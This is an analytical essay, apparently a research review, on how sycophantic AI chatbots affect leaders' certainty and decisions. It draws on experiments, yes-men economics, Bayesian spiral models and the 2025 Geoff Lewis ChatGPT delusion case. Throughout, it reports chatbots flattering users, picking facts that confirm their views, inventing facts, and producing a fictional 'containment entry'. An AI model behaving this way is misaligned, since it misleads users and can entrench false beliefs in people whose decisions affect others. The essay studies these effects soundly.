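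The more sycophantic chatbot helps separate these explanations. It stated fewer facts than the baseline chatbot and gave the correct answer less often, so people had less reason to become certain. Yet they became more certain on the tasks without a correct answer. In the discounting model, a user's certainty depends on how reliable AI advice is in general, not on how flattering a particular reply is, so the two chatbots should have had the same effect. At least some of the additional certainty therefore seems to come from agreement itself.

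The more sycophantic model also made people surer of the direction they had started in. Participants rated how likely it was that the right choice lay on one side of a dividing line, such as above or below $1.50 in the dictator game. After talking to the more sycophantic model, people who leaned in opposite directions gave ratings that were 0.12 standard deviations further apart than before, though their choices did not move further apart. Their ratings did not move apart after talking to the baseline model.

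In the experiment, the more sycophantic model thus left people's choices about as extreme as they would have been, but made people more certain of them. A president who still wanted the same sanctions after such a conversation might seem unaffected to the rest of the cabinet, but be harder to talk out of them.

Feeling more certain is also a poor sign that advice has helped. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions, designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with AI available almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. Their confidence nearly doubled. Real advice is seldom wrong every time, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the rise in confidence shows that people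 can become more certain after receiving an answer that contains no useful information.

### Whether commercial chatbots will become more agreeable

If ordinary chatbots moderate choices and more sycophantic ones do not, the effect of AI advice will depend on which kind companies sell. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline model, and none matched its more sycophantic one. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

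This makes it unlikely that the experiment used unusually frank chatbots. But the comparison covers only each model's first reply to a short message about an unfamiliar problem. It does not show how the models behave after weeks of conversation or with a stored profile of the user, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found to increase inappropriate agreement.

Users rated the more sycophantic model slightly less useful and enjoyable than the baseline model, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the fear that companies will compete to flatter users. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a validating chatbot to one that challenged them. The two findings are compatible, because people may like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide and dislike both more and less. Companies could then keep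 agreement at its present level, and AI advice would continue to moderate people's choices while making them more certain.

Participants also tended to want the chatbot for suitable problems, asking for it more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. The baseline model moved their views closer together about as much on the tasks where they wanted its help as on other tasks. Leaders would fit this pattern if they used AI mainly to check forecasts, but not if they asked it whether a rival deserves punishment.

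### How far the results extend to leaders

None of the participants ran a company or a government, and their decisions were unlike most that leaders face. Each conversation lasted four minutes at most. The baseline model's effect did not fade over the ten tasks, but each task was a new problem. A president may return to the same question about sanctions for months, starting each conversation from the conclusion of the last. Researchers have simulated how beliefs can escalate in such exchanges, but an experiment with one short conversation per problem cannot test whether they do.

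The stakes were also small. Most decisions were worth a few dollars, and only one of each participant's ten decisions would count. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people sought and followed AI advice less when they stood to gain from being right and lose from being wrong. Leaders with much at stake may rely less on the chatbot, so both its moderating information and its flattery would influence them less.

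Participants had never publicly argued for an answer to these problems, such as how to divide $3, or staked their reputation on one. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to identity, and cite the experiments on political attitudes and personal conflicts as suggestive evidence. Their own policy questions gave people little reason to defend their side, since they included an imaginary bill backed by both US parties and how much to spend on curing an imaginary disease. A president who promised sanctions during an election campaign, however, has a public position to defend.

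Leaders may also learn less from a chatbot than the participants did. A member of the public seeing a puzzle about water storage for the first time can easily overlook something, while a finance minister with a large staff has probably heard the main arguments about a budget. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who already have good information give the AI's estimate less weight, so convergence shrinks towards zero. The model doesn't predict that such users will become more extreme, unless the AI flatters them much more than they expect. But the evidence from the more sycophantic chatbot suggests that agreement could still make them more certain.

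But expertise does not necessarily make people resistant to an AI's influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each step, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, regardless of the analyst's view. Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, and the agent often led them to abandon a position they had already taken. The effect on their final recommendations was smaller and could have been due to chance. More than half still considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

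That agent held its position regardless of the user's, which is the opposite of sycophancy. The trial shows that people can converge without reaching a better answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, convergence came with smaller errors. Two leaders who consult the same model on a question such as whether to impose sanctions could both move towards its mistake, and each would look more moderate than before.

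Finally, participants decided alone. No colleague had objected before they consulted the chatbot or had to live with the choice afterwards. The chief executive in the earlier example became slightly more moderate, moving from 60 million dollars to 59 million. But if the conversation also made the executive surer of the figure, that added certainty might matter much more to the finance director who wants 40 million than the 1 million dollar reduction.

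## The case that power, rather than the chatbot, cuts leaders off from correction

Anyone who controls other people's pay and promotion gives them a reason to agree, and rulers had flatterers for thousands of years before AI. According to the third position on agreeable AI, the chatbot is therefore a late addition to a group of advisers who already agree with the leader. For example, the finance director who wants 40 million dollars for the new product may have stopped arguing for it long before the chief executive opened a chatbot.

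### Why subordinates report what the boss already thinks

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) gives the classic economic explanation. It assumes only that a boss wants people to work hard and has to judge their work subjectively, not that bosses are vain or workers are cowards.

Suppose a chief executive wants to know how many units a new product will sell. The finance director can find out by working hard, but the chief executive cannot observe the effort, and the true figure will arrive too late to affect this year's bonus. The chief executive has only a rough impression to compare the director's estimate with. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that the chief executive then has to pay more for estimates that come closer to that impression. This works well as long as the director has no idea what the chief executive thinks, because both are estimating the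 same number and the director's best chance of matching the chief executive is to find the truth.

The problem arises when the director can find out the chief executive's opinion. Suppose the research points to sales of 40,000 units, but a remark in the corridor suggests that the chief executive expects 60,000. If the remark is completely reliable, the director earns most by reporting 60,000. If it deserves about as much weight as the research, the best report is 50,000. A chief executive who hears 50,000 cannot tell whether the research produced that figure or the director raised a lower one. The director also has a reason to spend time finding out what the chief executive thinks instead of researching the market.

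Stronger incentives therefore increase effort but reduce honesty. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better with no incentive pay, and that the pressure to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions.

Economists have disputed how unavoidable this is. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that an optimal contract can make a worker both work hard and report truthfully, though it is hard to see how a president could use one with a foreign minister. Setting advisers against each other may not help either, since *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013) finds that competition can turn employees into yes-men.

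*Why Yes Men* points out a different weakness in Prendergast's model. If the model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment and stop employees from comparing notes, but real bosses with yes-men usually announce what they think. The post suggests that these bosses have superiors who take disagreement from below as a sign of incompetence, and that even chief executives have to impress investors and customers. If this conjecture is right, some leaders want the appearance of agreement more than they want a good estimate, and would have little use for a franker adviser.

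### How far the comparison with a chatbot holds

A chatbot trained on people's ratings is in a similar position to the finance director. Raters who cannot check an answer tend to reward one that seems right to them, just as the chief executive rewards a familiar number. Prendergast's remedy, weaker incentive pay, reduces conformity. Similarly, in Shapira and colleagues' account, a weaker push towards high-scoring replies reduces sycophancy. Both remedies give up some of the improvement that the incentive was meant to bring.

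The comparison fails in other ways. The director adapts to one particular boss, whereas a chatbot's tendency to agree comes largely from training on strangers' ratings before the conversation begins. There is no reason to expect it to flatter powerful people more than others. A leader also can't make it more honest by promising not to punish bad news, because its agreement doesn't come from fear of punishment.

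A leader can, however, withhold their opinion from a chatbot more easily than from a director who has worked with them for ten years and will guess it. A chatbot with no stored profile of the user has only the message to go on, so a neutrally worded question removes much of what it could agree with. The leader can also open a new conversation and argue the opposite side, which would be awkward to do with a colleague.

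Advisers can also pander when they have no career to protect. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Che, Dessein and Kartik model an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that the adviser ignores the value of choosing none of them. For example, if a president is considering three sanctions packages or no sanctions, an adviser who fears that the president will do nothing may recommend the package that looks best to the president, even when both would be better off with another. Che and colleagues did not study AI, but a chatbot trained to have its suggestions accepted could plausibly do the same.

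### What flattery does to chief executives

The best evidence on powerful people comes from *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011). Park and colleagues surveyed chief executives of US public companies with over $100 million in sales. They analysed 451 chief executives, along with replies from 3,135 executives and directors who were in a position to flatter them.

On the questionnaires, these contacts reported how often in the past year they had, for example, complimented the chief executive "in a way that slightly exaggerates" the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue. On average, they reported doing so 3.64 times and expressing agreement they did not fully feel 3.31 times. Much of this flattery was accurate but selective. One manager had praised a chief executive for leading a company through a rough patch without mentioning that industry conditions were improving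 at the same time.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing chief executives' ratings of their own strategic judgment and leadership with the ratings their contacts gave them. They measured changes in strategy over the following two years from company data, such as debt, range of businesses, and spending on advertising, research and equipment.

Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in flattery accounted for only about 6% of the differences in overconfidence. When their companies lagged behind competitors, overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy. Companies that stuck with their strategy tended to keep performing badly, and their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs. Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror* that heavily flattered chief executives of underperforming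 firms were up to 64% more likely to be dismissed.

Flattery seems to have changed how much chief executives trusted their own judgment, rather than keeping bad news from them. Park and colleagues asked how often contacts had passed on negative information about performance, competitors, or what investors and others thought of the company's leadership. Heavily flattered chief executives had heard about as much of it as the rest. They appear to have explained the warnings away, perhaps by blaming the economy or the people who carried out the strategy.

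Most of the flatterers were outside directors and executives at other companies, not subordinates, and the results held when the researchers left subordinates out. These people don't depend on the chief executive for a bonus, as the finance director in Prendergast's model does, but a well-connected chief executive can recommend them for another company's board. Chief executives with high status received more flattery, especially from people of lower status. This supports the view that power attracts flattery, though the power here is over a whole business elite and not only over one firm.

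The study cannot prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, since overconfident people may also attract flatterers. The results held after the researchers controlled for narcissism and, among 313 chief executives, for overconfidence in the previous year. But unlike the chatbot experiments, the study did not assign flattery at random, so those experiments provide better evidence of cause. Park and colleagues' study is still useful because it examined leaders making real decisions.

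The figures also give a rough idea of how much flattery a chatbot could add. The researchers sent questionnaires to about 13 contacts for each chief executive who had replied. At 3.64 exaggerated compliments per contact, each executive would receive about one a week. A chief executive who consults an agreeable chatbot every morning could easily receive more than that.

Human flattery also poses a risk to a leader's reputation that flattery in a private chat does not, because colleagues never see the chatbot's replies. *Too Naive to Lead*, a set of studies with 4,612 participants, found that observers often see leaders who grant favours to flatterers as naive. Leaders who worry about looking gullible therefore have a reason to keep human flatterers at a distance.

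### How a dictator ends up with poor advisers

*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) argues that yes-men are much more dangerous in government than in business, because a failing company eventually runs out of money and a government has no such automatic correction. Elections provide some correction in a democracy, but a dictator may not have even that.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model how a rational dictator comes to be badly advised. In each period the dictator is either safe or vulnerable to being overthrown, and does not know which. A cautious policy protects the dictator but requires a sacrifice. A risky policy requires none, but a vulnerable dictator who chooses it will fall. The dictator therefore appoints an adviser to assess the danger.

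The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability of reading the situation correctly. An adviser who sees danger can report it and earn a wage, w, or falsely reassure the dictator and hope for a reward, R, from the opposition. If the dictator survives, the liar suffers a punishment, π. Where q is the probability that the dictator is vulnerable, the adviser lies when

R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π).

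For example, suppose the dictator is vulnerable half the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 3. An adviser who is right 60% of the time will lie only for a reward above 3.67, but one who is right 90% of the time will lie for anything above 1.44. The more accurate adviser is almost certain that the dictator is about to fall, so lying carries little risk. The less accurate adviser is more likely to be mistaken, and so stays loyal unless the reward is larger.

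The dictator thus has to trade competence against loyalty, and loyalty matters more when the dictator has more to lose. Repression raises the stakes. Killing opponents makes a challenge less likely, but it also gives the dictator a reputation for killing, so a successor has more reason to execute a deposed dictator who might return to power and kill again. A dictator who fears this appoints less competent advisers, who make mistakes on all kinds of policy, including matters where nobody would gain by betraying the dictator. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble".

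Egorov and Sonin apply their model to Vladimir Putin, who increasingly relied on old personal connections and gave high-level posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support the war. The example fits the model but does not test it. They also acknowledge that disastrous decisions always had some arguments in their favour at the time.

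In this theory, the dictator's remaining advisers say what they believe, but they know too little. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes them as sycophants, which is slightly misleading because the model contains no flattery. The theory applies less well to chief executives, who have less to lose by appointing able people because they risk dismissal rather than execution.

A chatbot may solve only part of the dictator's problem. It has no reward to gain from the opposition, so in the model R would be zero and even the most competent adviser would stay loyal. But the dictator would still have to trust whoever built it, and it would need the information a competent adviser has, much of which comes from officials who have their own reasons to falsify it.

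### When the data repeat the ruler's assumptions

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can trap an autocracy in its own beliefs. A democratic government learns about its mistakes from voters, opposition parties and newspapers. An autocracy silences these critics, so its rulers are tempted to use AI to infer what people want from surveillance data. But officials alter figures that affect their careers, and citizens censor what they write. The ruler's ideology also influences what the system looks for. If the police mainly arrest members of a distrusted minority, a system trained on arrest records will flag more of that minority, and the resulting arrests will seem to prove the ruler right.

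The article appeared shortly before ChatGPT and is about systems that classify and predict, not chatbots that flatter. Making a chatbot less agreeable would not solve this problem, because even a model that doesn't flatter will report a good harvest if the harvest figures it reads have been falsified to show one.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and reported a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang used a Chinese company's system for detecting politically sensitive content to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service. Because users had censored themselves, the data contained too few of the statements a censor would need to recognise. Adding more Weibo posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter,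 which was uncensored, improved it significantly.

These results partly support Farrell and colleagues, since adding more of the regime's own data helped little. They also suggest that the regime can get around this problem by importing information from freer countries, and a chatbot trained on foreign text could be one source. But Yang tested how well a system detects forbidden opinions, which is a different task from telling a ruler that a policy has failed.

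### A franker adviser or a substitute for one

The historian Yuval Harari has argued that concentrating information in a few hands, the main handicap of autocracies, could become an advantage with AI. Farrell rejects this, for the reasons above. Harari's argument concerns how much information a state can process, but the models of yes-men suggest another reason for optimism about AI advisors. Generals risk their careers, or worse, when they predict defeat, and a chatbot faces no such risk. A president can also ask it embarrassing questions in private.

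Such an adviser would help most where the important facts are public. Egorov and Sonin say that Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to highly predictable defeats. An outsider with no secret intelligence could have given either government a useful warning. A chatbot would be less help in judging whether an army's tanks work, because it would have to rely on the defence ministry for that information.

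A chatbot can be an improvement without being completely impartial. A ruler whose ministers raise no objections would learn something even from a slanted selection like the one Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline model offered.

Pessimists argue that leaders will use AI in place of people who might object. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, consider systems that advise governments on whether to go to war. They expect humans to keep making the final decision, but warn that such systems might displace some of the people who now take part in it. Like Yarhi-Milo, they also fear that leaders will give a system's output too much authority. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues more broadly that AI weakens resistance to a regime by replacing workers and automating violence.

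People who object can also restrain a leader. A finance director can refuse to sign the accounts or take the matter to the board, and a general can demand an order in writing or resign. A chatbot may give the same warning as the general, but the leader can close the chat and ignore it. Replacing the general with a frank chatbot could therefore leave the leader better informed but less restrained.

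The two arguments are compatible, because the result depends on whom the chatbot replaces. A dictator whose only advisers are frightened ministers loses little candid advice by consulting a chatbot instead. A chief executive who stops consulting a blunt finance director loses much more, and would do better to consult both.

Park and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that better information would be enough in either case, because the flattered chief executives they studied had already heard the bad news. A chatbot that accurately reports falling sales and then praises the chief executive's strategic judgment might repeat the combination of bad news and flattery that kept those executives on a failing strategy. Its praise could also make the directors' praise more convincing, because people question a compliment less when they have already heard it from someone else.

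## Whether a careful listener can see through the flattery

A chief executive who knows that colleagues and chatbots flatter could try to correct for it by giving praise less weight and asking what each reply adds. If this worked, sycophancy would mainly endanger careless people. Researchers have tested the idea with mathematical models of listeners who reason perfectly and with experiments on real people.

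### How each new fact changes a belief

The models are based on Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to follow in odds. A president who is 50% sure that sanctions are working has odds of 1 to 1. Suppose the president learns that the neighbouring state's imports have fallen, which is 1.5 times as likely if the sanctions are working as if they are not. The rule multiplies the odds by 1.5, which makes the president 60% sure. A second fact of the same strength raises this to 69%, a fourth to 84%, and a twelfth to just over 99%. An equally strong fact that points the other way divides the odds by 1.5, so the result depends on how many more confirming than contradicting facts the president hears.

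This calculation is correct only if the president knows how the source chose the facts. Twelve net confirmations are strong evidence from an aide who passes on everything, but much weaker evidence from one who holds back bad news.

Chandra and colleagues published a model of this problem in February 2026. In each round of conversation, the user voices one of two opposing opinions, and is more likely to voice the one they believe more strongly. The bot then sees two facts and reports one, and the user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In some rounds the bot is impartial and picks a fact at random. In the others it is sycophantic and gives whichever reply will most increase the user's belief in the opinion they just voiced. It isn't designed to favor either opinion.

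A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps growing because each reply validates what the user just said. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief within 100 rounds.

### How an advisor can mislead with true statements

One bot in the model is a factual sycophant, which reports only true facts but picks those that favour the user's view. Suppose the president says the sanctions are working when they are not. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the president's view. An impartial bot therefore reports a supporting fact 40% of the time, and over many rounds the president learns the truth.

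The factual sycophant can report a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two facts supports the president's view. Both facts oppose it in only 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6), so the president hears support in the other 64%. If the president assumes the reported facts were chosen at random, this selection alone will tend to raise their confidence in the false view instead of lowering it.

When a president says, correctly, that the sanctions are failing, the same bot helps by reporting a supporting fact 84% of the time. An undecided president voices each opinion equally often, and so hears support for the false view 40% of the time, as with an impartial bot. The danger comes from a few early chance confirmations of the false view. In this model, once the president is about 71% sure of that view, which takes three net confirmations, further conversation makes the president surer of it on average.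 A calculation from the model's settings gives an undecided president about a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure of the false view if the bot is sycophantic in every round, compared with about 0.8% if it is impartial.

### Simulated conversations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 rates of sycophancy, from never to always. Every user began undecided. Trusting users assumed the bot was impartial. Informed users knew it might be sycophantic but not how often, and tried to work out the rate from its replies.

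For trusting users, the worst bot was one that invented facts when no true fact would please them. The rate of catastrophic spirals rose from almost zero with an impartial bot to 50% when the inventing bot was sycophantic in every round. Its replies then contained no information about the world, so users became certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice first. A bot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often. A sycophantic bot that stated only true facts caused fewer spirals than the one that invented them. Both sycophantic bots caused significantly more spirals than an impartial bot, even when they were sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds.

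Catastrophic spirals were far rarer among informed users, occurring in about 1% of conversations or fewer. But the inventing bot still misled these users more often than an impartial bot did, by a statistically significant margin, when it was sycophantic in 10 to 50% of rounds. The factual sycophant did the same at 20% and above. With 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of danger to any one informed user.

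The researchers chose the strength of the facts and the other settings arbitrarily, though they tried to keep them plausible. Starting users closer to the truth, or requiring more certainty before counting a spiral, lowered the rates without changing the pattern.

### Why moderate flattery is harder to detect

The inventing bot misled informed users less often once it was sycophantic in 60% of rounds or more. When a bot agrees with everything, the user soon learns that its agreement is worthless as evidence, ignores it and stays undecided.

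A bot that flatters half the time is harder to judge. A user who knew the rate would multiply the odds by only 1.14 for each confirmation, because the bot would often have agreed anyway. They would still divide the odds by 1.5 for each contradiction, because the bot never contradicts when it is flattering, so one contradiction would cancel about three confirmations. But the informed user has to infer the rate from the same replies. A run of agreement could mean the bot is flattering or the user is right, and this bot contradicts the user often enough to seem honest.

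Perfect reasoning provides some protection. If users have accurate expectations about the whole range of bots they might meet, those who start undecided will become 99% sure of something false in at most about 1% of conversations. But that limit applies to the average across bots, so the rate can be higher than 1% with a moderate flatterer and well below it with a blatant one.

For informed users, the factual sycophant was more dangerous than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when every statement is true. Another possible reason is that a factual sycophant can confirm an opinion only when a confirming fact exists, so its confirmations carry real information. Even if it flatters in every round, a user who knows this should still multiply the odds that the opinion is right by about 1.31 for each confirmation. A leader has the same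 difficulty with a minister who never lies but chooses what to mention.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) treats belief as something that drifts back to a resting point unless feedback sustains it. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. When neither view starts with an advantage, beliefs return to even odds if *a* is below 2*r*, where *r* measures how strongly they drift back. Above that threshold, the user settles into one view or the other.

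If *r* is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1. At *a* = 1.5 the user ends up about 84% sure of one view, and at *a* = 2 about 90% sure. Because *a* is the product of two parts, halving either would bring 1.5 down to 0.75, and the belief would drift back to even odds. A leader who cares less for praise could therefore gain as much as one who finds a franker chatbot. But the threshold comes from equations chosen partly for mathematical convenience, not from measurements of people.

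In the same model, strong outside evidence can dislodge an entrenched belief, but evidence that the bot selects to suit the user entrenches it further. Checking that each statement is true would not solve this. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing a bot by starting several separate conversations as a nearly undecided user, leaning slightly in a different direction each time, to see whether the bot's evidence changes sides with the leaning.

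### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a similar problem and then tested it on people. In their analysis, even a rational person without bias or vanity can be misled. The person tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and it replies with examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The person takes these for a fair sample of the world, so they seem to support the hypothesis, even though the chatbot chose them because of it.

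Suppose 100 officials are each 60% sure that a rival state is bluffing. Sixty tell the chatbot that the rival is bluffing, 40 say that it is not, and the chatbot gives each official examples that support what they said. After enough conversation, about 60 are almost certain that the rival is bluffing and about 40 are almost certain that it is not. Their average belief is still 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change, even though every official has become much more certain without learning anything about the rival state.

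The experiment adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants, recruited online, saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they increase by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. The table shows how four of the five groups did.

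| How the AI chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Baseline model, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The baseline model was an ordinary chatbot that nobody had told to confirm guesses, but in this game it acted as a factual sycophant, much like the model that had been told to. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so it cannot reveal that the guess is too narrow.

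Random sequences soon disproved narrow guesses, so the large fall in confidence among people who saw them was mostly justified. About 16% of these people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences, but missing ratings could not explain the 62-point gap between them and the baseline model's users. The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker. People who saw contradicting sequences did not discover the rule significantly more often than those who saw confirming ones, and their advantage over the baseline model's users was only just significant.

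In the fifth group, the AI praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants discovered the rule. Praise therefore did no obvious damage beyond what the baseline model did. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding, as Hedrih describes it, that one-sided facts, not validation, were the main cause of extremity and certainty.

Contradicting people's guesses also worked about half as well as showing random sequences. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "increases by two", but it still fits "increases by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. An adviser who always objects chooses evidence based on the leader's opinion, just as a flatterer does. A leader who wants to learn something new may do better with a source that doesn't know that opinion.

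The task was abstract and usually took less than six minutes, and a wrong guess had no consequences for the participants. Batista and Griffiths say that political beliefs might be harder to change because people hold them more firmly, or easier to change because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

### Whether a warning makes people careful

The informed user in the simulations knows about sycophancy and recalculates how much weight to give each reply. A warning provides only the knowledge. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether that knowledge is enough. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot set up like the approving one in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. One group saw no label during the chat, a second saw a banner saying only that the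 chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

The two warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People also considered it a little less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

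The results do not rule out a small benefit from warnings. The researchers decided beforehand that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations, and the data are consistent with warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Still, people seem to have thought less of the chatbot without revising the conclusions they drew from it.

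Ibrahim and colleagues offer the explanation that sycophancy works partly by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. They also suggest that people may believe a warning but think it applies to others. Leaders who are confident in their own judgment might be especially likely to think so, although the study did not test leaders. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which warnings failed to prevent overconfidence after political discussions, which are closer to a leader's work.

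### How average moderation and rare spirals can both occur

The models of spiralling seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of moderation, which they attribute to users discounting expected flattery. But discounting works only if the advisor has its own estimate for the user to recover. Chandra and colleagues' bot has no estimate and only selects which facts to present, so users can't work out what it omitted by discounting.

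The two experiments differ in a similar way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, someone estimating a tax bill could learn how tax brackets work from a flattering chatbot. In the rule-discovery game, people learned only from the sequences the AI selected. A leader who asks what a treaty says is like the person estimating a tax bill. One who asks for signs that a rival is weakening is more like a player in the game, because the answer depends on which signs the chatbot mentions.

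An average can also hide a few people who changed greatly. Suppose that after consulting a chatbot, 990 people become 2 points less extreme and ten become 50 points more extreme. The average falls by about 1.5 points, so researchers would correctly report that advice moderated opinions, even though ten people had moved dangerously far. Short conversations like those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would probably miss such people anyway. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a trusting user needs at least 12 replies on one question to go from undecided to 99% sure.

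How often this happens outside a simulation is unknown. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy rates of 50 to 70% across leading models. But Batista and Griffiths report that models in those tests switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7% of cases, so the 50 to 70% figure probably overstates how often agreement misleads. The simulated bots also offer only facts, whereas *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of chatbot messages in real delusional conversations attributed grand significance to the user.

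A spiral rate of 0.1% would mean a million people at a company with a billion users, but probably nobody among the world's roughly 200 heads of government. Still, a single spiral could matter enormously if that leader were deciding whether to start a war, so the average effect on leaders is a poor measure of the danger.

Most leaders also hear from people other than a chatbot, which Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out. A simple extension of their figures suggests how much those other sources might help. Suppose sanctions are failing but a president keeps insisting that they work, and in each round hears one fact from a factual sycophant and one from an impartial intelligence service. On average, the bot adds 0.28 net confirmations per round and the service removes 0.20, so the president still drifts slowly towards the false view. Two impartial facts per round would reverse the drift.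 If the bot invented a confirmation every time, reversing the drift would take more than five. These figures assume that the president gives every fact equal weight. A president who distrusts the intelligence service would need to hear more from it.

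## What the delusion cases of 2025 show, including that of a prominent investor

In 2025, journalists began reporting real conversations that resembled the simulated spirals. People had come to believe in conspiracies, scientific breakthroughs or spiritual missions over weeks of talking to a chatbot. Few of them had power over anyone else. Geoff Lewis was an exception. He was managing partner of Bedrock, an investment firm with billions of dollars under management. In November 2024, he announced that OpenAI was the largest holding across two of Bedrock's main funds.

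### What Geoff Lewis posted

On 15 July 2025, Lewis posted a video on X about what he called a "non-governmental system". Wilkins quotes it at length in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health…*. Lewis said that the system had targeted him over eight years, harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12 lives. He said it worked by making its targets look unstable. He counted unanswered emails and colleagues' whispered concern among its effects, so anyone who doubted his account could seem to be confirming it.

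Lewis also posted screenshots of his conversations with ChatGPT. In one, he asked for a "logged containment entry" about a "non-institutional semantic actor", and told the model to confirm that the entry was sealed and to exclude "interpretive pathology". ChatGPT replied with an entry number, an access level and a codename, "Mirrorthread". Readers soon noticed that the exchange resembled the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror stories in the form of secret reports.

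Wilkins quotes an explanation from the computer scientist Jeremy Howard in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. A prompt in a style common in a model's training text tends to produce more of that style, and the SCP site contains over 30 million words. Howard thought that Lewis had happened on phrases that made the model write in the site's style, and that its replies had then triggered Lewis.

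Lewis took the replies as corroboration. He wrote that over months ChatGPT had "independently recognized and sealed the pattern". Yarhi-Milo fears leaders will make the same mistake.

In *It Doesn’t Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre…*, Tangermann reports that another X user tested how independent the replies were. When the user asked ChatGPT about the entry number in Lewis's screenshot, it replied that it knew of no such archive and that the entry might be an internet hoax. After he pasted in several posts and one prompt from Lewis, it produced a similar secret file, which it called a hypothetical reconstruction when he questioned it. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that the file came from the wording of the prompts.

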